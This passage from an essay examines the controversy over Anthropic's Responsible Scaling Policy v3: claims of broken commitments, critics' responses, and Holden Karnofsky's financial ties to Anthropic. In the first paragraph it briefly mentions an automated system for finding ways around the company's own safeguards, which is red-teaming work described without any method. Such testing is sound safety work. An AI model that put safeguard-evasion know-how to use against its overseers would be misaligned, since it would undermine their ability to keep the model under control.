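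Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably, particularly because they thought the risk assessments and the roadmap would make Anthropic more transparent. They also thought it better, on balance, for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. However, they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports, based on the company's own comparison, that it reached one goal about three months early by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards.

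### Promises and interests

Many people who had trusted the old policy felt misled. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, but excused Karnofsky because his own statements had seemed consistent. Another reader disagreed, quoting the promise in the Carnegie paper to delay AI "if needed". Karnofsky replied with a later passage in the paper suggesting that companies might stop keeping their commitments if a less careful rival is close to overtaking them.

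Karnofsky defends himself better than he defends Anthropic. He wrote that the company's policy had always warned that it might abandon key commitments if others didn't make similar ones. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in the second version.

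The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Mowshowitz thought the company was right to announce the change openly, but had broken promises people relied on and made future agreements between developers harder. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples of who promised what, or of who made important plans because of those promises.

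Other critics were more concerned with his family's money. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that people could write so much about the decision without mentioning that Karnofsky stood to become a billionaire through his wife, Anthropic's president, if the company went public. Anthropic has since filed the registration document required to go public, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

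Open Philanthropy and Anthropic had ties beyond one marriage. In 2023, Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while he was in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, though Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and pledged any returns to philanthropy. Carlsmith also left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, in November 2025, to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. One would expect these moves from people who believed the series and took its advice to work where AI is made. As a result, some of the people who argued that AI would be enormously important now work for a company that profits if they are right.

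In a 2023 post supporting Responsible Scaling Policies, Karnofsky disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. Readers can therefore allow for a bias, though they can't determine its size from the disclosure.

Karnofsky's emphasis has changed since 2021. He wrote then that the world might need global coordination to reduce the pressure to race, and warned that people would overrate competition partly because helping one company get ahead is lucrative. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he no longer saw the race as a coordination problem, and thought it was a mistake for responsible companies to slow down alone. The two positions are compatible, since he had allowed in 2021 that a cautious person might want someone trustworthy to hurry and build up a lead. He had also found less political support for slowing AI than he had expected. But his 2021 warning about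 money now applies to him, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the change comes from this new evidence and how much from his circumstances.
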